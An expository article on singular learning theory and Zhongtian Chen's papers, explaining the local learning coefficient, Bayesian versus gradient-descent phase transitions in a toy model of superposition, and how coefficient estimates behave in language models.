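# Zhongtian Chen on phase transitions and learning coefficients in neural networks

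## What is a learning coefficient, and what has Zhongtian Chen studied with it?

Zhongtian Chen is a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory (SLT). SLT is a Bayesian theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology developed it, largely with tools from algebraic geometry. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures a solution's complexity by how little room the parameters have to move before the model's error rises.

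Chen has co-written two papers that use this number. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a very small network whose solutions look like regular polygons, and asked whether its sudden changes during training match the jumps that occur in Bayesian learning as data accumulate. Chen and Edmund Lau contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Jake Mendel, Susan Wei and Daniel Murfet. All but Mendel listed Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics as their affiliation. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) studied language models and argued that estimates of the coefficient are affected only by the stronger patterns, or "modes", in the text. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety non-profit, according to *Daniel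 Murfet (Dan)*, a profile on the site of MATS, an AI safety training programme. Because both papers are joint work, the views in them belong to all their co-authors together.

### Loss, prior and posterior

A model has $d$ adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together make up a point $w$ in $d$-dimensional space. Its loss on $n$ data points is

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(x_i \mid w),$$

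which is low when the model gives high probability to the data that turned up. $L(w)$, without the subscript, is the same quantity averaged over the true source of the data. Ordinary training looks for a single $w$ with low loss. A Bayesian instead starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a distribution over all parameter settings, and updates it to a posterior proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$. Because $n$ multiplies the loss in the exponent, small differences soon matter a great deal: at $n = 10{,}000$, a setting whose loss is worse by 0.001 has its weight cut by a factor of about 22,000.

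In textbook statistics, this posterior becomes approximately Gaussian as $n$ grows. Near the best parameter $w^*$, the loss is approximately a constant plus $\frac12 (w-w^*)^\top H (w-w^*)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Exponentiating this quadratic gives a Gaussian whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in each of the $d$ directions. Integrating the Gaussian and taking minus the logarithm gives a complexity penalty of $\frac d2 \log n$, to which every parameter contributes equally. This is the penalty term in the widely used Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

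The argument requires that different parameter settings give different predictions and that the Fisher information matrix be positive definite. This matrix measures how fast the predictions change as the parameters move, and if it is positive definite, moving the parameters in any direction changes the predictions to first order. Statisticians call a model regular if it meets both conditions and singular if it doesn't.

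Neural networks are singular, and a network with two weights in a row, $f(x) = abx$, shows why. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the function unchanged. If the correct output is always zero, the best settings are all the pairs with $ab = 0$. These form a cross made of the two axes, which a Gaussian cannot fit. The Gaussian integral also fails because it divides by the square root of the determinant of $H$, which is now zero. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, showed that the Fisher matrix is also degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights in feedforward networks of ReLU units (units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero). They concluded that using the BIC as a reason to reject large networks is a mathematical error. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*,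 counts almost all models that extract hidden structure as singular, including mixture models, matrix factorisations and Boltzmann machines.

### Measuring complexity by volume

If $d/2$ is the wrong penalty, something has to replace it. Take a local minimum $w^*$ of $L$ and a small ball around it that contains no lower loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is within $\epsilon$ of $L(w^*)$. Watanabe proved that as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero,

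$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ a positive rational number and $m$ a positive whole number. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Watanabe had worked mainly with a single coefficient for the whole parameter space (algebraic geometers know it as the real log canonical threshold). The local version, in a form that one can apply to an individual trained network, comes from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

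Three losses with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, make the exponent concrete.

- For $u^2 + v^2$, the points with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt\epsilon$. Its area is $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. This is the regular case, and 1 is $d/2$ with $d = 2$.
- For $(u+v)^2$, one can raise $u$ and lower $v$ by the same amount at no cost. The low-loss points form a diagonal strip whose width is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and whose length does not depend on $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = \frac12$.
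- For $u^4$, the parameter $v$ does nothing, and $u$ only has to stay within $\epsilon^{1/4}$ of zero. Again the region is a strip, but a wider one at small $\epsilon$, and $\lambda = \frac14$.

If the tolerance is made a hundred times stricter, the disc loses 99% of its area, the diagonal strip loses 90%, and the last strip loses only about 68%. A low learning coefficient means that many good parameters remain even when the tolerance is strict.

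For the first two losses, the learning coefficient is half the number of non-zero eigenvalues of $H$. This rule fails for the third, $u^4$, because all its second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the count gives no effective parameters even though the loss constrains $u$. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to the theory, uses a similar example to motivate the definition by volume. When a loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their coefficients add, so $u^2 + v^4$ has $\lambda = \frac34$. Murfet and colleagues treat $2\lambda$ as the effective number of parameters near a solution, though it need not be a whole number.

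The logarithmic factor appears when $m$ is larger than 1. The two-weight network above has loss proportional to $(ab)^2$ when the correct output is zero. Inside the square where both weights lie between $-1$ and $1$, the area with $(ab)^2 < \epsilon$ is $4\sqrt\epsilon\,(1 + \frac12\log\frac1\epsilon)$, so $\lambda = \frac12$ and $m = 2$. The logarithm comes from the point where the arms of the cross meet.

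$\lambda$ does not depend on steepness. The loss $100u^2 + 100v^2$ gives a disc with a hundredth of the area that $u^2 + v^2$ gives, but the area still scales as $\epsilon$. The LLC therefore differs from older measures of how "flat" a minimum is, which use its curvature. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves the LLC unchanged, whereas rescaling a network's weights can change curvature measures. They also interpret $\lambda$ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error tolerance is halved.

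The learning coefficient measures complexity relative to the model. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model, $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The identity function has coefficient $\frac12$ and the lookup table $\frac1{16}$, so by this measure the lookup table is simpler. They consider the example contrived and conjecture that in real networks the coefficient may be closer to an intrinsic notion of simplicity.

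### Fit against complexity

The LLC matters in Bayesian learning because of a formula for the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight (before normalisation) in a region of parameter space:

$$F_n = -\log \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

Here $w^*$ is the best parameter in the region, $\lambda$ and $m$ are the values at $w^*$, and the last term stays bounded as $n$ grows. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior probability. The second term follows roughly from the volume law. With $n$ data points, a parameter has posterior weight comparable to the best parameter's only if its loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum. The volume of such parameters is about $n^{-\lambda}$, and its negative logarithm is about $\lambda \log n$. In a regular model, $\lambda = d/2$ and the formula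 reduces to the BIC.

Now suppose that one region contains a crude solution with loss 0.10 and $\lambda = 2$, and another contains a finer solution with loss 0.09 and $\lambda = 5$. Leaving out the lower-order terms, the crude solution's free energy is lower by $3\log n - 0.01n$. At $n = 1{,}000$ this difference is about 10.7, which gives the crude solution roughly 45,000 times the posterior weight of the finer one. The two free energies are equal near $n = 2{,}300$, and by $n = 5{,}000$ the finer solution's is lower by about 24. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the solution with the lower loss always has more posterior weight once there is enough data. The change is abrupt because posterior weight depends exponentially on free energy. Chen and colleagues call the regions phases and the switch a Bayesian phase transition.

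The theorem applies when $n$ is large. When $n$ is small, the terms omitted above can determine the result. The theorem also requires a technical condition called relatively finite variance, which holds automatically if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, as in many synthetic experiments. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

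A second theorem of Watanabe's explains the name "learning coefficient". If one predicts by averaging over the whole posterior, the expected error on new data, measured as the divergence from the true distribution, is about $\lambda/n$. Murfet and colleagues point out that if one predicts with a single best-fitting parameter instead, a different and generally larger constant replaces $\lambda$. Standard training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps to reduce the loss on random batches of data. It produces a single parameter setting, so the theorem does not directly bound the error of a trained network.

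### Estimating the coefficient

Exact values of $\lambda$ are hard to derive even for deep linear networks, which do nothing but multiply matrices. For anything larger researchers use the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right].$$

The expectation is over parameters drawn from a distribution proportional to $\exp\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\}$. The estimate is the average rise in loss from perturbing the trained parameters in this way, multiplied by $n\beta$.

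Scaling by $n\beta$ makes each direction contribute the same amount as in the volume calculation. If the loss rises as $\mu u^2$ along a direction, the draws spread out until the average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$, whatever the steepness $\mu$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\frac12$. For $u^4$ the same calculation gives $\frac14$, and an unused direction adds nothing.

The estimate depends on three settings, including the number of data points in the loss, $n$, and the inverse temperature $\beta$, which determines how strongly the draws concentrate at low loss. Lau and colleagues set $\beta$ to $1/\log n$, which is about 0.07 for a million data points. They relied on a theorem from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) that, at this temperature, the average of $nL_n$ over the posterior agrees with the free energy in its leading terms. Subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$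 from this average leaves $\lambda\log n$, and dividing by $\log n$ gives the estimator. Chen and Murfet note that later work often uses other values of $\beta$ because the sampling behaves better, and that Watanabe's theory allows any fixed multiple of $1/\log n$.

The third setting, the localisation strength $\gamma$, acts like a spring that ties the draws to $w^*$. Without it they could wander off to a different solution. Too stiff a spring hides the landscape, as one can see from a formula that Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give for quadratic losses. In the notation used here, a direction in which the second derivative of the loss is $\mu$ contributes

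$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}.$$

With $n\beta = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 1$, a direction with $\mu = 0.1$ contributes 0.495, almost the full amount, while one with $\mu = 0.0001$ contributes only 0.045.

The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is close to ordinary training with noise added. With step size $s$, each update is

$$\Delta w = \frac s2\left[-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma(w^*-w)\right] + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } s,$$

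where $L_B$ is the loss on a random batch. The first term pulls downhill, the second back towards $w^*$, and the noise keeps the parameters moving. One discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest. In the 2023 paper Chen and colleagues computed the gradient on the full dataset instead of on batches, with $\gamma = 1$, a step size of 0.001 and 500 steps.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theoretical values exist, and the estimates tracked those values closely. This is good evidence that the sampler works on large networks, but weaker evidence that it works on networks with nonlinear units, for which the true values are mostly unknown. On ResNet18, an image classifier, they could only compare estimates with each other. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with a lower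 LLC and better test accuracy. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that replacing a hard-edged ball with the spring leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable $\gamma$.

### Why measure it during training?

The motive for tracking this number through training comes from developmental interpretability, a research programme that tries to understand a network by studying how its internal structure forms. In *Phase transitions in learning machines*, Murfet described the aim as using phase transitions as the basic unit for understanding a network's computation. The loss curve can miss these transitions because the loss can stay level while the network reorganises, and two networks with equal loss may have found quite different solutions. Researchers can also measure the LLC at every checkpoint, without having to know in advance what structure to look for. They have since used it to mark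 stages of learning in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Ji and colleagues report that it and related methods have been applied to language models of 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model of 9 billion.

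## Does gradient descent follow the jumps that Bayesian theory predicts?

The free energy formula describes how a posterior shifts as data accumulate. SGD instead updates a single parameter setting while the dataset stays fixed. Yet its loss curve often stays flat for a while and then drops suddenly. To compare these drops with the Bayesian jumps, Chen and colleagues needed a network small enough that they could list its solutions and calculate some of the learning coefficients exactly. They chose the toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022 to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions.

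### Six inputs in a plane

The main version in the paper has six inputs. In each example exactly one of them is active, at a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the six numbers into two with a $2\times 6$ matrix $W$, expands them again with the transpose of the same matrix, adds a bias to each output and applies a ReLU:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The output should equal the input, and the loss is the average squared error.

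Each input $i$ has a column $W_i$ of the matrix, which is an arrow in the plane. When input $i$ is active at strength $\mu$, output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu\, W_i\cdot W_j + b_j)$. Output $i$ should be close to $\mu$ and all the others should be zero. If two arrows are at least a right angle apart, their dot product is zero or negative, and the ReLU removes the unwanted signal as long as the bias isn't positive. Inputs whose arrows are closer than that interfere with each other.

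Only four arrows fit in the plane without interference. A square of arrows of length 1, with zero biases, reconstructs four inputs perfectly and omits the other two. Each omitted input adds $1/18$ to the loss, for a total of 0.111. In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and the loss is lowest with arrows of length 1.17 and biases of $-0.28$. The negative bias keeps a neighbour's output at zero until the active input passes about two thirds of full strength. The pentagon's loss is 0.06874, of which 0.0556 comes from the one input it omits. A hexagon represents all six inputs, but its arrows are only 60 degrees apart. Its loss of 0.04819 comes entirely from interference and distortion caused by the biases.

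These polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero and training slows down. Symmetry explains most of this. Each arrow of a regular polygon has neighbours at equal angles on either side, so their effects cancel and turning the arrow slightly doesn't change the loss to first order. All the lengths have the same derivative, and so do all the biases, which leaves two equations for two unknowns, the common length and the common bias. Chen and colleagues solved these numerically and found polygons with five, six, seven and eight corners. For larger numbers of inputs up to 203, excluding multiples of four, they found no solution in which every input has its own corner. An ignored input does not disturb the polygon, because its arrow has length zero and its bias is negative, so its output stays at zero under any small change.

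One can now calculate the learning coefficients of the hexagon and pentagon by hand, as half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. The network has 18 parameters, 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating the whole hexagon changes no dot product, so it doesn't change the loss. The loss rises quadratically in the other 17 directions, which gives $\lambda = 8.5$. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow (two numbers) and its bias can also move freely, which leaves 14 directions and $\lambda = 7$. The count fails for squares, because the second derivatives of the loss there depend on the direction of approach. With six inputs, only estimates are available for the squares' coefficients.

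### A jump near 600 data points

The pentagon has the higher loss and the lower learning coefficient, so the free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon as $n$ grows. With the values above, the difference between their free energies is

$$F_{6} - F_{5} \approx -0.02055\,n + 1.5\log n + 2.7535,$$

which reaches zero at $n = 601$. The switch is fairly gradual. By this formula the pentagon has about six times the hexagon's posterior weight at $n = 500$, and the hexagon has about six times the pentagon's at $n = 700$.

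The constant, 2.7535, is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from the prior, a standard Gaussian, which penalises a solution by half the squared length of its parameter vector. This penalty is 6.38 for the hexagon and 3.62 for the pentagon. Without the constant, the crossing falls at about 445 data points, and near the crossing each unit added to the constant moves it by about 55. Chen and colleagues write that these constant terms are not well understood and that they assume the prior contributes most. A full calculation would also include the curvature of the loss and the amount of room along the pentagon's flat directions. The 3.62 is also a lower bound, since the sixth bias can take any negative value. The loss and the learning coefficients alone therefore predict a jump somewhere in the hundreds, and the closer match with experiment depends on this approximate constant.

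The researchers looked for the jump by sampling parameters from the actual posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard gradient-based method. For each value of $n$ they generated 10 datasets and drew 3,000 samples per dataset. They classified each sample by the number of corners of the shape its arrows span and the number of positive biases. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between $n = 600$ and $n = 700$. Two smaller versions also behaved as predicted. With four inputs the square, which has zero loss, dominated at every $n$, and with five inputs the posterior moved from square to pentagon.

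The method works only over a limited range of sample sizes. Below about $n = 400$, the posterior is so spread out that many samples resemble no known polygon, and the authors warn against reading much into the agreement there. At $n = 4{,}000$, most sampler runs stay in the region where they started. Within the workable range, the results are good evidence that an asymptotic formula can describe a real posterior at a modest sample size, though the model has only 18 parameters.

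### What happened under SGD

For the first set of SGD runs, Chen and colleagues used 30 random seeds, a dataset of 1,000 points and batches of 20. They started each run close to a square, because runs from there tend to pass through several high-loss critical points early. About a quarter of the runs made a transition. In the second set, 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at $n = 100$.

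In both sets the loss settled on plateaus whose heights matched the losses of polygons from the paper's list of 18. Most of the 18 are variants of the square, labeled with superscripts. A plus marks an ignored input whose output is a small constant, $1/12$, instead of zero, which lowers the loss by $1/144$. A minus marks a corner that a large negative bias has switched off. The first run shown in the paper went from $4^{++-}$ to $4^{+}$ to $5$.

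| Polygon | Inputs rebuilt | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4^{++-}$ | 3 | 0.1528 | 4.1 (estimate) |
| $4^{+}$ | 4 | 0.1042 | 5.8 (estimate) |
| $5$ | 5 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| $5^{+}$ | 5 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| $6$ | 6 | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

At each step the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose, a pattern the authors call "opposing staircases". They saw it in all eight kinds of transition they recorded.

The estimated LLC values are less reliable than the direction of the steps between them. For the most degenerate squares, the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. This happened because the SGLD sampler, at its standard step size, left the starting polygon for one with lower loss. In a separate calculation, the researchers cut the step size by a factor of 20 to 2,000 and discarded the sampling runs that still left the starting polygon. This removed the negative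 values and gave estimates of 7.7 for the pentagon (true value 7) and 9.0 for the hexagon (true value 8.5). They could not tune the sampler this way during training because they did not know in advance which polygon a training run would visit.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

From these results Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one solution to another, the same two solutions swap places at some sample size in the ranking of phases by posterior weight. Neither has to be the dominant phase.

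A transition in training lowers the loss. If we ignore the constant terms, the two free energy curves then cross exactly when the later solution has the higher learning coefficient. Murfet made the same point in an online discussion, calling this condition the only real obstruction when $n$ is large enough. One can therefore test the hypothesis without sampling a posterior, by comparing LLC estimates from before and after a transition. A transition in which loss and LLC both fell would count against the hypothesis.

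Six of the eight transitions passed. The other two were inconclusive because the predicted crossings lie at very small $n$, where the constants matter most. In one of the two, the squares before and after the transition have estimated LLCs of 1.62 and 1.69, each with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so it is unclear which is larger.

This test was easy to pass in this model, however. Across the paper's list of 18 polygons, the one with the lower loss has the higher estimated LLC in all but two of the 153 pairs. Almost any move to a polygon with lower loss would therefore have produced opposing staircases, whatever determines where SGD goes next. A simpler reading of the pattern is that reconstructing another input lowers the loss and constrains more parameters, so the loss falls as the LLC rises. The paper itself cites earlier work on deep linear networks, where training moves from simple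 to complex solutions and the explanation doesn't require a posterior.

The hypothesis also makes the stricter prediction that if training passes through solutions in the same order as the posterior does, a plot of loss against LLC should get flatter with each step, because later jumps need more data per unit of reduction in loss. The observed paths are consistent with this, though Chen and coauthors find the flattening hard to see around the step from $4^{+}$ to $5$.

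Direct evidence is even weaker, because no transition has appeared clearly in both experiments. The posterior's jump from pentagon to hexagon never appeared under SGD. The step from $4^{+}$ to $5$ appeared under SGD, but the predicted Bayesian transition is near $n = 380$, just below the range where the posterior samples are reliable. The step from $5$ to $5^{+}$ also occurred in training. By the same formula, the posterior weights of those two phases cross near $n = 1{,}600$, when each is less than a hundred-millionth of the hexagon's. This crossing still counts as an antecedent under the definition, but it has no visible effect on the posterior.

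Chen and colleagues state that Bayesian transitions and transitions during SGD training need not match. Which region dominates the posterior depends only on the regions' total weights, whereas SGD has to travel from one region to the other, and the two may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss. They suggest that each training update may have a low probability of taking the network from the pentagon to the hexagon.

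In the model's equations, no training example produces a gradient for a pentagon's sixth arrow or its bias while the sixth output is zero for every input and the arrow is too short to activate the other outputs. Because the gradient is zero for each example separately, random batches don't help, and plain SGD leaves these three parameters unchanged. The observed step from $5$ to $5^{+}$ therefore requires a sixth unit that still responds to something. SGLD would move the three parameters because it adds noise in every direction. If run for long enough with small steps, it would visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior weight.

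The same three flat directions affect the posterior and SGD differently. They give the pentagon its low learning coefficient, and therefore extra posterior volume at small $n$, but they also hold SGD in place because there is no slope to follow. At $n = 1{,}000$, the size of the training set in these runs, the formula gives the hexagon about 1,700 times the pentagon's posterior weight, yet none of the recorded transitions ends at a hexagon. In this model, SGD and the posterior move between the same critical points in the same general direction, but how strongly the posterior favors one critical point over another does not predict whether or when SGD will move there.

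### Timing, rewards and transformers

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tried to predict how long transitions take. It borrowed a law from chemistry and proposed that the time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on modular addition, a task on which networks can "grok", meaning that they memorise the training examples first and generalise only much later. In the 168 runs that grokked, the relation had the expected sign but was weak. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the slope had the wrong sign, but it flipped when transitions were detected with a cruder method. Lakkapragada judged this second test inconclusive. One reason to expect problems is that in chemistry the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the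 difference between their energies. Nobody has a good way to measure such barriers in a network, which Lakkapragada lists as an open problem.

Staircases do appear outside the toy model. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable. Their agent searched a grid for a piece of cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Next it took a fixed route to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and in the last phase it went straight to the cheese, wherever that was. Regret dropped sharply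 at each change while the estimated LLC rose. The middle policy illustrates the theory's prediction well, since it is simple, does well in a common case and precedes the better but more complex policy.

The results for transformers are less clear-cut. For *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000, had to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training and divided each run into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. Most stages matched a recognisable change in the model. The language model first learned which word fragments tend to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, and then formed an "induction circuit", which continues a pattern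 that appeared earlier in the text. Runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

But the LLC sometimes fell. In the language model, it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the first half of the induction circuit was forming. In the regression model, it fell through two long stages, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, while performance on typical inputs kept improving. During those stages, many weights in the final normalisation layer shrank to zero, so the output no longer depended on many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall.

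The antecedent hypothesis has trouble with these cases. If the later solution has both lower loss and a lower LLC, its free energy is lower at every sample size and no switch can occur, unless the constant terms strongly favour the earlier solution. The stages do not clearly refute the hypothesis, though, because they last for thousands of steps and nobody has shown that they begin and end at critical points, as the hypothesis requires. A fall in the LLC also lowers the free energy, so it fits a general tendency towards solutions with more posterior weight, even though it does not fit a pattern in which the loss falls and the LLC rises at each step. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

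## What does a learning coefficient estimate measure in a language model?

The local learning coefficient is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a trained language model is probably not at one. Away from a minimum, the sampler used for the estimate can move to parameters with lower loss and give a negative result, as it did for some of the squares in the toy model. Yet estimates for language models are usually positive and change smoothly during training. Hoogland and colleagues speculated that the estimator was in effect measuring a different loss function, one that has a critical point at the trained parameters.

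Chen and Murfet suggested that this other function could be the loss on a simplified version of the text, which keeps the strong patterns and drops the weak ones. This required a definition of a pattern and a way to rank patterns by strength.

### Patterns as modes

A table can list the probability $q(y\mid x)$ that a continuation $y$ follows a context $x$, with one column for every context and one row for every continuation. Each context or continuation is a short string of tokens (words or word fragments). The table is a matrix, so it is also a linear map that turns a weighting of contexts into a weighting of the continuations they lead to.

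Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Chen and Murfet first give each context a weight according to its frequency, which amounts to multiplying column $x$ by $\sqrt{q(x)}$. The decomposition is then

$$q(y\mid x)\sqrt{q(x)} = \sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha\, u_\alpha(y)\, v_\alpha(x).$$

Each piece $\alpha$ is a mode. It links contexts with large values in $v_\alpha$ to continuations with large values in $u_\alpha$. The vectors all have length 1, and those of different modes are at right angles, so the singular value $\sigma_\alpha$ alone gives the mode's strength.

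In the simplest case, $y$ always follows $x$ and never follows anything else. Column $x$ then has a single non-zero entry, $\sqrt{q(x)}$, which is also the only non-zero entry in its row. The pair is a mode by itself, and its strength is the square root of its probability. A pair with probability 0.01 has strength 0.1, and one with probability 0.0001 has strength 0.01.

If several contexts always lead to the same continuation, and no other context leads to it, they form one mode whose strength is the square root of their combined probability. Chen and Murfet's lemma for this case has an extra factor of the square root of the number of contexts. This looks like a slip, because with the frequency weighting the squared strengths of all the modes add up to at most 1.

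Chen and Murfet also looked for modes in 15,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. One mode links "in response", "in order", "were subjected" and many other two-token contexts to the continuation "to". Another links openings such as "(ii" and "(v" to a closing bracket. The decomposition finds recognisable patterns, but these examples don't test the ranking by strength because they left out the frequency weighting here. Without it, a mode's strength depends on how many different contexts share a continuation, however rare those contexts are. The "to" mode has a singular value of 46.18, about what 2,100 contexts would give if "to" always followed each of them.

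### Cutting away the weak modes

Chen and Murfet then choose a cutoff and discard every mode weaker than it. The remaining table may contain negative numbers, so they take the closest probability distribution, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that the retained modes can form. They call this the effective distribution.

The definition fails in the simplest case. If the discarded mode is a pair that always occurs together, every retained mode is zero for that context, so no combination of them can give its continuations probabilities that add up to 1. One could repair this by falling back on overall token frequencies for such contexts. The repair would leave the main theorem intact, because the proof works for any replacement distribution that meets two conditions throughout the region the sampler visits:

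- Gradient-insensitivity: the gradients of the loss on the original and the replacement distribution differ by less than a constant $A$.
- Log-probability-insensitivity: the two losses themselves differ by less than a constant $B$.

The modes therefore enter the theorem only through $A$ and $B$, so its relevance to language models depends on whether discarding weak modes keeps these constants small. Chen and Murfet argue that $A$ should be small because a network cannot learn what it has no capacity for. If the text contains more exclusive pairs than the network can memorise, small changes to the weights should barely help with the remaining pairs. They also cite work in cognitive science according to which networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, so the gradient towards weak patterns should be small until the network has learned the strong ones.

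The case for a small $B$ is weaker. It assumes that every discarded mode is an exclusive pair. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and one bit of entropy per token, such pairs have little effect on the loss once contexts are longer than about 33 tokens, because any particular long context is very rare. But in real text, a common word like "the" follows a huge number of contexts. Chen and Murfet offer the calculation only as a plausibility argument.

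### Two chains with the same noise

Write $\hat\lambda$ for the estimate computed with the original text and $\hat\lambda^{(\chi)}$ for the one computed with the effective distribution. If both conditions hold, then with high probability, for enough data and a constant step size,

$$\left|\hat\lambda-\hat\lambda^{(\chi)}\right| < \frac{n\beta\, Q A}{\gamma/(n\beta)-M}+2n\beta B,$$

apart from terms that can be made as small as one likes. $Q$ is the steepest slope of the loss in the region, and $M$ limits its curvature, meaning how fast the gradient can change from point to point. The theorem requires $M$ to be less than $\gamma/(n\beta)$, the strength of the spring that ties the sampler to the trained parameters divided by the weight on the loss.

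The proof follows two SGLD chains that start at the same point and receive the same random noise. One uses gradients from the original text and the other uses gradients from the effective distribution. Because the noise is identical, it cancels when one subtracts one chain from the other. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance between them after $t$ steps and $s$ is the step size, then

$$\Delta_{t+1}\le\left[1-\tfrac s2(\gamma-n\beta M)\right]\Delta_t+\tfrac s2\,n\beta A.$$

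The spring pulls the chains together, curvature may push them apart, and the mismatch between the gradients adds a little to the gap at every step. If the spring is stronger than the curvature term, the gap cannot grow beyond the level where these effects balance, $A/(\gamma/(n\beta)-M)$. Multiplying this bound by the steepest slope $Q$ bounds the resulting difference in loss, and multiplying again by $n\beta$ bounds the resulting difference between the estimates. The term $2n\beta B$ accounts for switching from one loss function to the other, once at the sampled parameters and once at the trained ones.

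This argument holds only if batches are large enough that every batch gradient is close to the gradient on all the data. Chen and Murfet call this requirement a weakness of their treatment, since the point of SGLD is to use small batches. They expect the errors from small batches to average out over many steps, but they don't prove it.

### The limit on curvature

For Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and Murfet report using $n\beta=10$ and $\gamma=300$, so the theorem requires $M<30$. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers. Their nearest figure came from a trained ResNet with 270,000 parameters, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) was about 150. Halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$ would raise the limit to 120, the same order of magnitude as the ResNet's value, but they concede this would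 not help if $M$ were many times larger.

Chen and Murfet consider $Q<10$ reasonable because gradient norms stayed below 10, except for rare spikes, in training runs of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. If $M=20$ and $Q=10$, the bound becomes $10A+20B$. If $A$ were 0.5 and $B$ were 0.25, the two estimates would differ by less than 10. Chen and Murfet did not measure $A$ or $B$, so they have not shown that the bound is small for any language model.

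Settings in later work vary widely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$ for Pythia models, which would put the limit at 10. *Patterning* (2026) used the same values in its language-model experiments. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used $n\beta=300$ and $\gamma=50{,}000$ for a reward model with 9 billion parameters, giving a limit of about 167.

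On a quadratic loss, a spring strong enough to satisfy the theorem makes the estimator behave more like an older measure of flatness than like a learning coefficient. A direction with second derivative $\mu$ contributes $\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$ to the estimate. The theorem requires $n\beta\mu<\gamma$, so the contribution is less than $\frac14$ instead of the full $\frac12$. It is also roughly proportional to $\mu$, so the estimate mostly adds up the curvatures, whose sizes don't affect the true coefficient. Ji and colleagues describe the same behaviour at low inverse temperature, where the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures.

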